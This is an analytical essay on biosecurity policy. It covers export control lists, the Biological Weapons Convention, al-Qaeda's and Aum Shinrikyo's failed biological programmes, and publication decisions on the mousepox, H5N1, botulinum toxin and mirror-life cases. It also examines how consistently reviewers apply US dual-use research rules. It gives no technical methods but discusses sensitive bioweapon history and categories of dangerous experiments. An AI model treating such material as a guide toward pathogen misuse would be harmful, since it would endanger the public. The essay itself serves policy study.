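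Under a separate rule, an exporter should not be able to avoid the controls by building a listed component into an unlisted product if the component is the main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Governments consider the component's quantity, its value and the know-how involved.

Brockmann finds that many states would rather use catch-all controls and talk to the people developing an emerging technology than rush to add it to a list. This approach is flexible, but a catch-all control only works if the exporter or the authorities suspect something, and a careful buyer with a plausible story and a respectable address may give them no reason to. The no-undercut policy also does not apply when a government refuses an unlisted item under a catch-all control, so another member can approve the same sale without consulting that government. Members are only encouraged to share information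 about such refusals.

### The Biological Weapons Convention bans by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975, contains no list of agents or equipment. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They make the same promise about weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

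The same vial can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. Like the Fink report's outcome categories, this wording does not go out of date when someone discovers or creates a new agent. It also gives an attacker no information. But the ban is of little direct use at a border, because inspectors cannot see what a shipment is for, and even a large quantity may have an innocent explanation.

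Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges states to prevent transfers that might help anyone acquire biological weapons, and the Australia Group presents export licensing as a way to meet that duty. Governments look more closely at exports of listed items, even when nobody suspects the buyer. Catch-all controls, like the treaty, depend on what the goods are for, so they can apply to any item, listed or not.

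Article X protects international cooperation in biology for peaceful purposes, and some governments think the lists violate it. China sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on "peaceful uses" in 2021, 2022 and 2024, which many states understood as criticism of export control groups whose members choose one another. Brockmann links support for the resolutions to developing countries' long-standing complaints about sanctions, refused licences and other barriers to technology. The Australia Group replies that effective controls give suppliers the confidence to sell sensitive goods. All its members voted against the resolutions or abstained, but Kazakhstan, then the only non-member that had formally adopted the group's guidelines, voted for all three.

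## Has naming dangers in public helped anyone to cause them?

The people who published these lists accepted some risk that a name or a category would help an attacker. The best evidence that this can happen comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about biological and chemical weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had overlooked these extremely dangerous weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings that they were simple to make from materials anyone could get.

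Bostrom's term for this is an attention hazard, and here someone who acted on one describes it himself.

### Where the message came from

Alan Cullison, a reporter for the Wall Street Journal, bought two computers in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed they had been stolen from Atef's office. Cullison and a colleague reported on the files that December, and he quoted the message in the *Atlantic Monthly* in September 2004. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, reproduces the passage alongside other evidence.

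Nobody can check the seller's story, but it fits documents found at a half-built laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp. These included letters to al-Zawahiri from a microbiologist working on the same programme. The message was also private, so al-Zawahiri was not trying to frighten the public. But he was recommending a project to a colleague, and saying that the enemy had a long head start made the project sound more urgent.

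George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, gave a different account from al-Zawahiri's. He wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who in November 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Critics called the claim greatly exaggerated. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

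Both accounts could be partly true, since the Tokyo attack caused much of the American alarm. Al-Qaeda had a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. The warnings may therefore have only turned an existing ambition towards biology.

### General alarm is a different thing from a list

The warnings al-Zawahiri describes were very general. They went as far as the class of agent, the second step on the six-step scale, and included a claim that the weapons were easy to make. He does not say that they named a pathogen or an outcome. The Australia Group's list and the select agent list already existed in some form in 1999, but the published passage mentions neither.

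The claim about ease may have done more harm than naming the weapon. People already know that disease kills, but a small group with little money also needs a reason to think it could succeed. The select agent list and the Australia Group's lists don't provide one, since they name things that need a licence, without information on how hard those things would be to misuse. The Fink report comes closer to providing one, because the committee said it chose its experiments partly for their feasibility.

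Al-Zawahiri also found a published book about these weapons useful, partly because it led him to other books and to articles in scientific journals, which he asked Atef to have someone obtain. A good bibliography saves a reader a lot of searching, and the official lists don't contain one.

Lewis and colleagues treat the al-Qaeda case as settled, writing that American concern over bioterrorism prompted the group to start its programme. They also cite the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which governments renounced the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Japan concluded from the renunciation that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, then developed them and used them in the Second World War. This example is closer to an official list than the al-Qaeda message is, because a treaty is a formal public statement of what governments fear. But Lewis and colleagues give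 it only half a sentence and rely on another historian. The Protocol also named only a class of weapon, and it applied to states with their own armies and laboratories.

Neither example shows that a longer or more detailed list would have been more harmful, because the damaging information in both was about as vague as it could be. Removing names from a list would not have prevented either case. Saying nothing in public about biological weapons might have, but it would also have made a treaty against them impossible.

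### What al-Qaeda achieved

Al-Zawahiri and Atef started their programme in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri had already decided that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who used his professional standing to look for information and materials in Europe. He reported that he could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccine needed to protect staff, and he complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

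His successor was a Malaysian former army officer with a bachelor's degree, who worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in late 2001. Malaysian police arrested him that December, and none of this work led to an attack.

The WMD Commission, a US presidential commission on intelligence, rated the programme somewhat more highly. Its *Case Study*, published in March 2005, calls the programme extensive, well organised and further along than analysts had believed before the war. Some intelligence reports claimed that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of its main agent, but the commission warned that questions remained about the reports' reliability. It also found that the war had confirmed an earlier judgement that al-Qaeda had no large-scale biological capability.

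The commission would not name the main agent and called it "Agent X", but the Combating Terrorism Center article applies the commission's finding to anthrax without qualification. The commission said that, in general, it left out details because they might help adversaries defeat American intelligence gathering. An official body may therefore keep a name secret to hide what it knows, even when an attacker would learn nothing about biology from the name.

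Al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons with almost no effort, but the lack of a suitable strain, money and skilled people willing to do the work held it back. A similar public warning could matter more to a group that already had those things, though such a group would probably include someone who did not need the warning.

### Aum Shinrikyo chose what its members could do

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than al-Qaeda's programme, and its status as a religious organisation gave it some protection from the Japanese authorities. Its members first tried biological agents in 1990. They added chemical weapons in 1993, after their biological attempts had hurt nobody, and killed people with a chemical weapon in 1994 and 1995.

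*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on long interviews with senior members of the cult, some on death row. It concludes that the cult's biological programme failed and that its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the lead author, former US navy secretary Richard Danzig, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but working with bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". This is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and seldom manage to write down.

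The cult's switch from one kind of weapon to the other suggests that its choice depended heavily on what its members found they could do. If it had been following an official list, it would have had no obvious reason to switch, because biological agents were as prominent in government warnings after 1993 as before. This is an inference from the order of events, and it does not establish what first gave the cult's leaders the idea.

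*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, a study of why the programme failed, argues that a deadly biological attack may be far harder to carry out than sometimes claimed. It names two obstacles, getting a dangerous strain and spreading it. The Combating Terrorism Center article reports that the cult released anthrax from a Tokyo building in the summer of 1993, but had only a harmless strain used to make vaccines. Al-Qaeda's microbiologist also could not get a dangerous strain. Both groups knew the name of the agent they wanted, but that was not enough to get a dangerous form of it. Controls on who may hold and ship the agent are aimed at this obstacle, and they depend on publishing its name.

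Aum is only one group, though, and its failure alone doesn't show how much was due to the difficulty of the work and how much to the cult's incompetence. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the cult a key data point because there are so few cases. It adds that the failed biological programme has had far less attention than the chemical attacks. The 1993 attempt was also more than thirty years ago, and techniques that the cult's biologists failed to master may be easier now.

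### Mousepox: full publication in 2001

Messages and recollections from attackers are rare. There are more cases of legitimate scientists who got an alarming result and had to decide what to publish. The first such case to become famous came before the Fink report and helped shape it.

Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, critics feared that someone might use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine. In the Fink report's terms, the experiment had shown how to make a vaccine ineffective.

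The researchers published their paper in full, including its methods, in 2001. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. Some experts later said that the paper had helped the security field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs. Others thought that the information could only endanger people.

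A second group of scientists at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If the result was predictable, the paper gave a skilled attacker little new information, though it still confirmed that the idea worked. It would also mean that the right time for a decision was before the experiment, because once the mice had died, the scientists could only publish a dangerous result or suppress one that others could reach.

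### The NSABB's options

The NSABB tried to give scientists more than that choice. Its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, part of the board's 2007 framework, provides a series of questions and then a list of options for research that somebody has already judged to be dual-use research of concern.

The questions concern what the information adds. A reviewer asks whether it is new, whether an attacker would have to combine it with other information, and whether that other information is already available. The reviewer also considers how much skill the misuse would take, how soon it could happen and whether a defence exists. The same exercise covers the benefits, along with the chance that the public will misunderstand the work or that the press will sensationalise it. If the risks still call for some action, there are three things to adjust:

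- **Content.** The scientists can publish the work as it stands, add an explanation of its value and of the safety measures they took, or remove particular details.
- **Timing.** They can publish at once or wait until an agreed condition is met, such as one that makes the information less risky.
- **Distribution.** They can set no limit, give the work only to people who need it, or not publish it at all.

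The board wanted any restriction to be "the rare exception rather than the rule". It recognised that limited distribution was unrealistic for most scientific journals, and thought it better suited to an early stage of a project, when health or security officials might need time to prepare a defence.

The board did not discuss a drawback of one item on the menu, the added explanation. It may state that the work has dual-use potential and that the authors took care over it. This reassures the public, but every other reader also learns that experts consider the result dangerous. A writer who includes such a statement cannot, in the same paper, follow one of the suggestions from Lewis and colleagues, which is to publish a discovery while deliberately not pointing out how someone could misuse it.

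Like the Fink committee, the NSABB warned that results get out long before publication. Its diagram of the research process adds grant applications, departmental seminars and student theses to the ways this can happen.

### The H5N1 papers and the board's reversal

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. The virus seldom spreads between people, but the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases by early 2018. A second virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. The US policies' term for what the work did is increased transmissibility.

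That December, the NSABB chose from its list of options to modify the content. It advised that both papers report their conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never before recommended withholding details from a paper. Officials began looking for a way to give the full version to scientists who needed it. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of research, which lasted about a year. A WHO meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

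On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June, so the details stayed out of print for about half a year after the board's first recommendation.

The board gave several reasons. The revised papers were clearer, and the board judged that they did not contain information that would immediately enable misuse. New evidence suggested that the findings could help scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Countries also depend on one another for warning of a pandemic, and might share less if the United States withheld results. Finally, nobody had found a workable way to send the details to some scientists and keep them from everyone else.

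The US government had issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) the day before the vote, and the policy's list of 15 agents included bird flu of this kind. The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export that needed a licence, the same kind of control that applies to a fermenter, and granted the licence in April.

The six dissenting votes show that the same facts could have supported a different decision. Opponents thought that publishing the genetic details would make it much easier for someone to produce a harmful strain, while supporters thought that health officials could not look for a threat without knowing what it looked like. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the adversaries in this dilemma. Publishing more helps a person who wants to misuse the virus, but publishing less leaves people worse prepared for a virus that evolves by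 itself.

The episode is poor support for restricting a result at a late stage. Fouchier had already spoken in public, and months of headlines then publicized which experiment had alarmed the US government. Lewis and colleagues argue more generally that a public dispute over whether to release information also draws attention to it, reveals to attackers which approaches experts fear, and may reward scientists who want notoriety or citations. If the board had said nothing, far fewer people would have heard of the work.

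### The toxin that was withheld in 2013

In 2013, researchers announced the discovery of a form of botulinum toxin in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The toxin seemed to have what the US policies call resistance to treatment, although the researchers had found this property, not created it. With the journal's consent, they withheld the genetic sequence from public databases, because publishing it could have made it easier for an attacker to obtain a toxin that doctors could not yet treat.

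Other scientists published the sequence at the end of 2014, a little over a year later. Tests that contradicted the original claim about treatment followed in 2015, so the public had the frightening claim for well over a year without the correction.

Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary that accompanied the later tests. It accepted that scientists should identify and reduce such risks, but called it unethical to "impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Letting discoverers decide what to withhold makes such motives hard to detect. A laboratory that keeps its data to itself also keeps its lead over other laboratories, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its motive is safety or competition.

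Delaying publication until a condition was met, one of the NSABB's options, was reasonable in principle. The natural condition was that someone develop a treatment, but that takes longer when fewer laboratories have the data, so withholding the data helps prolong the delay. It would have been better to send the sequence early to several independent laboratories that could test the claim, and to set a date for reviewing the decision.

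### The mirror-life warning of 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*. They feared that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants. They asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to fund such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. At least one of the 38, the biologist Kate Adamala, had previously worked towards making a mirror cell.

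The scientists who warned about mirror life had no experimental result to withhold. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with their article, so they explained the danger far more fully than a list does. They judged that the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major advances. Almost no one could therefore use the warning to cause harm for the time being, but funders could act on it at once. The US Government did so in July 2026, when it included mirror organisms in its prohibition on funding.

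Lewis and colleagues recommend this kind of warning, which anticipates a hazard before anyone does the work. Of the four cases, only this warning came early enough to change which experiments scientists would do. However, its safety depends on the forecast. If the techniques become cheap sooner than expected, a report that is harmless now will have told people about the danger years in advance. Less than two years have passed, which is too soon to know.

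### Did the categories and the list catch these cases?

Two of the four cases came before the 2012 US policy, but its grid can be applied to all of them.

| Case | Outcome in the 2012 policy | Among its 15 agents? | How long details were withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Defeating a vaccine | No | Not at all |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | Increased transmissibility | Yes | About half a year |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Resistance to treatment, though found and not created | Yes | A little over a year |
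| Mirror life, 2024 | None that clearly fits | No | No result existed |

The outcome categories match the cases better than the list of agents does. Under the list, a university that repeated the mousepox experiment in 2013 would have had no duty to review it, even though it was the best-known example of the problem. This is weak evidence for the categories, because the Fink committee already had the mousepox paper when it wrote them, and officials had spent months on H5N1 when they wrote the 2012 policy. The two later cases, the toxin and mirror life, are a fairer test. The toxin fits only loosely, since its discoverers were studying a natural sample, and mirror life needed a footnote.

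Lewis and colleagues regard lists of select agents and experiments of concern as useful prompts for extra caution, and they ask scientists to watch for misuse of work that the lists don't cover.

### Deciding who gains more

More broadly, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that scientists should ask who gains more from a disclosure, those who want to prevent harm or those who want to cause it, and then look for the form of disclosure that most favours the first group. Lewis and colleagues think that choosing between openness and secrecy is the wrong question, because either can backfire.

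Whether naming a danger helps an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. Information is especially risky when it can replace something scarce, such as money or a skilled colleague, but adds little when the attacker needs things no document can supply. Al-Qaeda wanted a specialist, so publicly naming a category of dangerous research would not have solved its main problem, while written instructions good enough to replace the specialist would have been valuable.

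Lewis and colleagues also judge each case by its worst plausible outcome. For the toxin, they expect at most a new means of terror, and think the benefit of faster testing might well justify at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst outcome is a threat to civilisation, so the case for publishing has to meet a higher standard. But the scientists involved were more cautious about the toxin, withholding its sequence while publishing the mousepox paper in full.

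Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. The toxin case shows a difficulty with this advice, since the researchers' caution made it harder for anyone to resolve their uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable, but they give no rule for cases in which that information is itself hazardous.

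They suggest options between full publication and silence, such as checking the identity of people who ask for data, writing in terms that only specialists understand, and relying on the fact that papers seldom convey tacit knowledge. They concede that each has drawbacks and may work less well as science becomes more accessible. The paper dates from 2018, before anyone could ask an AI model to explain a technical article in plain language, so relying on jargon has probably lost much of its value since.

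All this advice concerns discoveries. It is usually easier to judge who gains more from a public list, because the people who must comply need the names far more than an attacker does. It gets harder when a list identifies something that few people have thought of.

### What the absence of attacks can prove

No publicly known attack was inspired by the Fink report, the DURC policies, the select agent list or the Australia Group lists, and none used the mousepox, H5N1 or toxin results. This record doesn't prove that publication was safe, but a little arithmetic can help estimate how strongly it supports that conclusion.

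Suppose that the lists would cause an average of λ attacks over the years since their publication, and that investigators have a chance r of discovering the part a list played in any one of them. If the attacks are independent of one another, the probability that nobody ever traces an attack to a list is

P(none traced) = e^(−λr).

If the lists are harmless, λ is zero and the probability of a clean record is 1. If they cause one attack on average, and investigators would notice the connection one time in five, the probability is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. A clean record is therefore nearly as likely if the lists cause one attack as if they cause none. If they caused ten attacks on average, the probability would fall to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a clean record is evidence against the idea that lists prompt many attacks, and very weak evidence about whether they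 might prompt one.

Biological attacks are rare for reasons unrelated to lists. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no terrorist had carried out a biological attack on that scale. If the difficulty of the work and a lack of interest were enough to prevent such attacks, a list could have encouraged several people without leading to an attack.

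A count of attacks would miss those people. It would also miss al-Qaeda's programme, the best-documented case of an attention hazard, because the programme never led to an attack. Counting programmes and attempts would be more informative, but they are much harder to detect. One US counterterrorism official told the WMD Commission that his colleagues might still not have understood the size of al-Qaeda's programme "if it hadn't been for finding a couple key pieces of paper". The message about the enemy's warnings survived because a reporter happened to buy the computer it was stored on.

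The deadliest kind of attacker may leave even less evidence of having used a public list. A trained microbiologist, the kind of person officials suspected of sending the anthrax letters, would not need a list, and nobody would find it suspicious if he had consulted one for his work.

A clean record also leaves out any attacks that the lists prevented. If a supplier refuses to ship a listed agent to a stranger, the stranger's plans may never come to light. Nobody has good figures for these cases, so the net effect of publishing the lists is as uncertain as the harm.

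Better evidence would come from the people who ran weapons programmes, or from their papers. Investigators could look for copies of the lists among seized documents and ask prisoners what first drew their attention to a particular agent. Danzig and colleagues interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo on death row, but Japan executed 13 members of the group in 2018, including those the team had interviewed, so that source is largely gone.

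## Do readers agree on what the categories cover?

A category can be safe to publish but too vague to use. If reviewers at two universities would classify the same experiment differently, how the experiment is handled depends partly on where the scientist works, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether either university broke the rules.

Officials expected this difficulty. In June 2012, Amy Patterson, then NIH's associate director for science policy, told advisers to the NIH director that deciding what counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC) was "more of a judgment call" than reviewing research on animals, human subjects or recombinant DNA (Patterson 2012, *Dual Use Research of Concern*). The first federal DURC policy was then less than three months old. Patterson added that scientists' training does not normally cover how someone could misuse their work.

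### How to measure agreement

A direct test of whether readers agree is to have several reviewers judge the same proposals independently and then compare their verdicts. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* argues that data on reviewers' judgement are critical to improving how institutions manage dual-use risks. None of the US policies came with such a test.

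The results would need careful handling, because most biology is plainly harmless and reviewers will agree about it. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 proposals and each flags ten as DURC, but only two proposals are on both lists. They agree about 984 of the 1,000, or 98.4%, which sounds excellent. But at least one of them flagged 18 proposals, and they agree about only two of those. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

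κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of proposals on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Here p₀ is 0.984, pₑ is 0.9802 and κ is about 0.19. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These numbers are invented, but a claim that real reviewers mostly agree would need the same check.

### A workshop on the 2024 policy

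Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) give the fullest account of how practitioners read the 2024 policy, in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. They held a two-day workshop at the University of Nevada, Reno, in October 2024, seven months before the policy was due to take effect. The 45 participants included biosafety officers, chairs of local biosafety committees, compliance managers and researchers from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories. The first day covered DURC, and the second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). Participants held 16 discussions in randomly assigned small groups and two with everyone together. The organisers promised anonymity so that participants would speak frankly.

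The transcribed recordings ran to more than 200,000 words, too many to code line by line. The researchers read the transcripts closely and wrote memos about the patterns they noticed. They turned the memos into a set of themes, then used software to sort all the transcripts by theme. This approach, called grounded theory, draws its themes from the material instead of from a hypothesis fixed beforehand. One researcher led the analysis and discussed it with the others at regular meetings. The article reports no check on whether a second analyst, working alone, would have sorted the remarks the same way.

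### What participants found unclear

Participants called the policy wordy and repetitive, but many of their complaints were about words of degree, such as "likely", "highly", "significant" and "minor modification", which they did not know how to interpret. One pointed out that "highly transmissible" has a technical meaning in epidemiology, which the drafters seemed to have ignored. They also disagreed about "pandemic", because HIV and the common cold have both spread around the world and the group could not settle whether to count them. Another participant was afraid of overlooking a pathogen that qualified, and equally afraid that a committee member would think every pathogen qualified.

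Other complaints concerned procedure. Participants did not know who would carry out inspections or whether they had to review projects already under way. They also asked what a risk mitigation plan should contain and who would judge it. Patterson's 2012 presentation had answered part of this with a list of options, including redesigning the experiment, adding security measures, watching for worrying results and, in rare cases, restricting what scientists publish.

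Some participants who complained had overlooked parts of the policy. One asked how anyone could define "directly" in the phrase "directly misapplied", but the 2024 definition had dropped that word. The same person asked what "reasonably" meant, although the policy explained "reasonably anticipated" in terms of a non-trivial likelihood. Another worried that the host-range outcome would cover all the *E. coli* on campus, but that part of the policy applied only to listed agents, which did not include ordinary laboratory strains. Gillum and colleagues also repeat the claim that the policy covered only human pathogens, which was true of PEPPs but not of the listed agents.

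When professionals misread a policy because they overlooked a definition, its drafters still have a problem. They need to shorten the text or improve training, rather than write a definition as they would if it were missing.

Participants also tended to guess at what the policy "really" meant, beyond its wording. The person worried about *E. coli* guessed that the drafters had in mind changes that let a microbe infect humans, but admitted that the policy did not specify this. Each such guess may be sensible, but two institutions that guess differently will follow different rules while both believe they are complying.

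Researchers may also exploit the vagueness. One participant predicted that they would become "wordsmiths" who describe their projects to avoid review. This is easier with outcome categories than with agent lists, because a reviewer starts from the applicant's own prediction of what an experiment will do. An applicant who holds a listed microbe has less freedom in how to describe the work.

A participant who had served on an intelligence panel told the workshop that the policy addressed a real risk that was very hard to explain outside a classified setting. If that is right, reviewers apply the categories without knowing what prompted officials to write them, so they have little guidance in borderline cases.

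### What participants asked for

Most participants wanted the policy improved rather than ended. They asked for more precise definitions, guidance issued with the rules, an official they could call, and a role in the drafting. Some wanted a regulation with fines. One suggested borrowing the language of intelligence reports, which distinguish high, medium and low confidence.

They repeatedly asked for case studies showing which real publications had worried officials and why, so that they could explain the policy to scientists at their own institutions. Shared examples would probably help reviewers reach the same verdict. The Fink committee illustrated its seven classes for the same reason. However, an official collection of the most alarming papers would be an attention hazard, because it would show an attacker which papers to read.

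A safer collection could consist of invented projects, cases that scientists have already debated in public, and projects that reviewers decided were not DURC. A project that falls just short of the definition shows the boundary about as well as one that just meets it, and usually reveals less that someone could misuse.

The workshop is limited as evidence, mainly because nobody asked the participants to classify the same projects. Gillum and colleagues establish that experienced people found the policy hard to apply, and they explain why, but they cannot show how often those people would have reached different verdicts. The 45 participants also do not represent US biosafety staff in general, because the organisers invited them through professional networks and chose them for variety. They had a reason to find fault with the policy, since their institutions would have had to do the extra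 reviews without extra money. Gillum and colleagues use quotations to illustrate the most common themes, but do not report how many people held each view.

### How many projects the categories caught

Counts of reviewed projects also show how agencies have used the categories. NIH officials said that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the DURC policies, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

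Those projects involved at least one of the 15 agents. The counts would be more revealing if they also showed how many projects involved one of the seven outcomes, and how many of those met the definition of DURC. In its original policy, the U.S. government (2012) told agencies to identify every project within the policy's scope and decide which ones were DURC, so the agencies should have these figures. HHS agencies sent the White House a report on their DURC projects in December 2024, but GAO found that they did not share such results with the public.

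There is a public count for P3CO, the separate review of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens that HHS set up in 2017. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four projects, all of which NIH had judged scientifically worthwhile:

| Referred to the panel | Panel's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019 |
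| 2019 | Work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest of the project |
| 2024 | Work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of it |

The two projects from 2018 had already passed scientific review in 2013, before the government's 2014 funding pause stopped the relevant experiments. The panel therefore received only two new proposals in roughly its first seven years.

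Such a small number could mean that this kind of research is rare, or that agencies refer too little of it. GAO examined P3CO in 2023 and concluded that the framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. As a result, HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that HHS develop and document a standard for "reasonably anticipated". HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025.

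Many more people believe that their workplace does DURC. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of people who work at US institutions, 123 of 350 respondents (35%) said that theirs did. The share was 52% at government institutions and 17% at commercial ones. These are shares of respondents, not projects, and each respondent judged what counted as DURC. Some may have included projects that went to review but didn't meet the definition.

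The survey also found that people at institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report such research. Institutions with riskier projects may hire more biosafety staff. But larger teams may also recognise more DURC, in which case the number of projects reported depends partly on how hard people looked for them.

Information about how reviewers decide has long been scarce. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how such reviews spread after the Fink report. For example, three large British funders adopted procedures for grant applications in 2005. But there was little public explanation of how reviewers made their assessments in practice.

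### What the health department tells the public

In a 2026 report, GAO concluded that HHS agencies had suitable procedures for assessing risky research but told the public too little about the results. It recommended that the agencies regularly publish the outcomes of their reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks and the total number of projects involving higher-risk pathogens. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but promised to be transparent once the new policy was in place.

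Officials were divided on publishing the information. Those at the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, said they did not publish it because nobody required them to. Officials at ASPR and CDC favoured releasing general information, such as how many proposals agencies had reviewed and rejected because of the risks. CDC officials cautioned that some details might be proprietary or raise security concerns.

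That caution is reasonable for individual proposals, but it hardly applies to totals, which describe no technique and identify no laboratory. On its web page, ASPR withholds the 2024 proposal because NIH did not fund it, not because publication would be dangerous. It is the only one of the four projects that NIH rejected completely, so even a general explanation of the decision could have taught other reviewers a good deal.

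GAO's own work shows how easily readers can give one term different meanings. In 2016, the NSABB proposed "gain-of-function research of concern" for a small set of experiments that could produce highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogens with pandemic potential. GAO later used the term for research that changes a microbe's traits in any way that could increase illness or death among people, even indirectly through damage to farming. When a publication did not use the term, GAO's staff decided whether the research qualified.

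They included experiments on vaccinating wild animals against a disease that people can also catch, although GAO acknowledged that the work did not make the disease more likely to spread to people. Those experiments probably would not have counted under the NSABB's definition.

Reviewers who agree about the risks may still disagree about the benefits. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, four thought this kind of research had helped produce vaccines and treatments and four did not. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but reviewers on both sides will have to apply any rule that weighs benefits against dangers.

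### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research dropped the agent list and put more weight on judgement. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who thought the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch has long argued for stricter controls on this research, so his criticism is not a defence of the old rules. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, was harsher, and thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

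The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight of pathogen research but objected to the policy the day after its release. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad, the penalties high, and the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written". The society represents scientists whose funding is at stake, and its prediction that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks has not yet been tested. Its complaint about the distinction is easier to check, and it matters because only potential DGOF research can still receive federal money.

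The government has a reasonable case for a single standard. *Mapping variation* quotes an earlier federal policy on the need for "a common understanding" of research oversight at all institutions. Until 2026, a project might fall under one policy because of its microbe, another because of its likely result, or neither. With one definition for every agency and microbe, nobody has to work out which framework applies. An independent body that sees difficult cases from across the country could also notice, as a local committee cannot, when two institutions treat similar projects differently.

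People share a standard only if they read it the same way. Critics in 2026 complained about vague wording, much as the Reno participants had about the 2024 policy, so the longer agent list had not removed the ambiguity.

### Clarity and coverage

A participant in the Reno workshop called the choice between lists and definitions a "weird stalemate". A list of agents gives people the guidance they need, but they may then assume that anything not on the list is acceptable. A strict definition has the same drawback, while a loose one gives little guidance.

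How much a rule covers, and how much it leaves to judgement, depends on how it combines names with outcomes.

| Rule | Example | What it misses | Where reviewers can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named agent is enough | Most select agent rules | Agents that nobody has listed | Mainly on whether a strain is the one named |
| The project needs a named agent and a listed outcome | The 2012 grid | Unlisted agents, whatever the experiment does to them | On the likely result and how serious it is |
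| The project meets the grid or an open definition | The 2024 policy | Unlisted agents that fall short of the open definition | On the grid's questions, and on what could cause a pandemic |
| Any agent counts if the outcome and consequences are serious enough | The 2026 policy | Little in principle, but in practice whatever researchers fail to recognise | On almost every borderline project |

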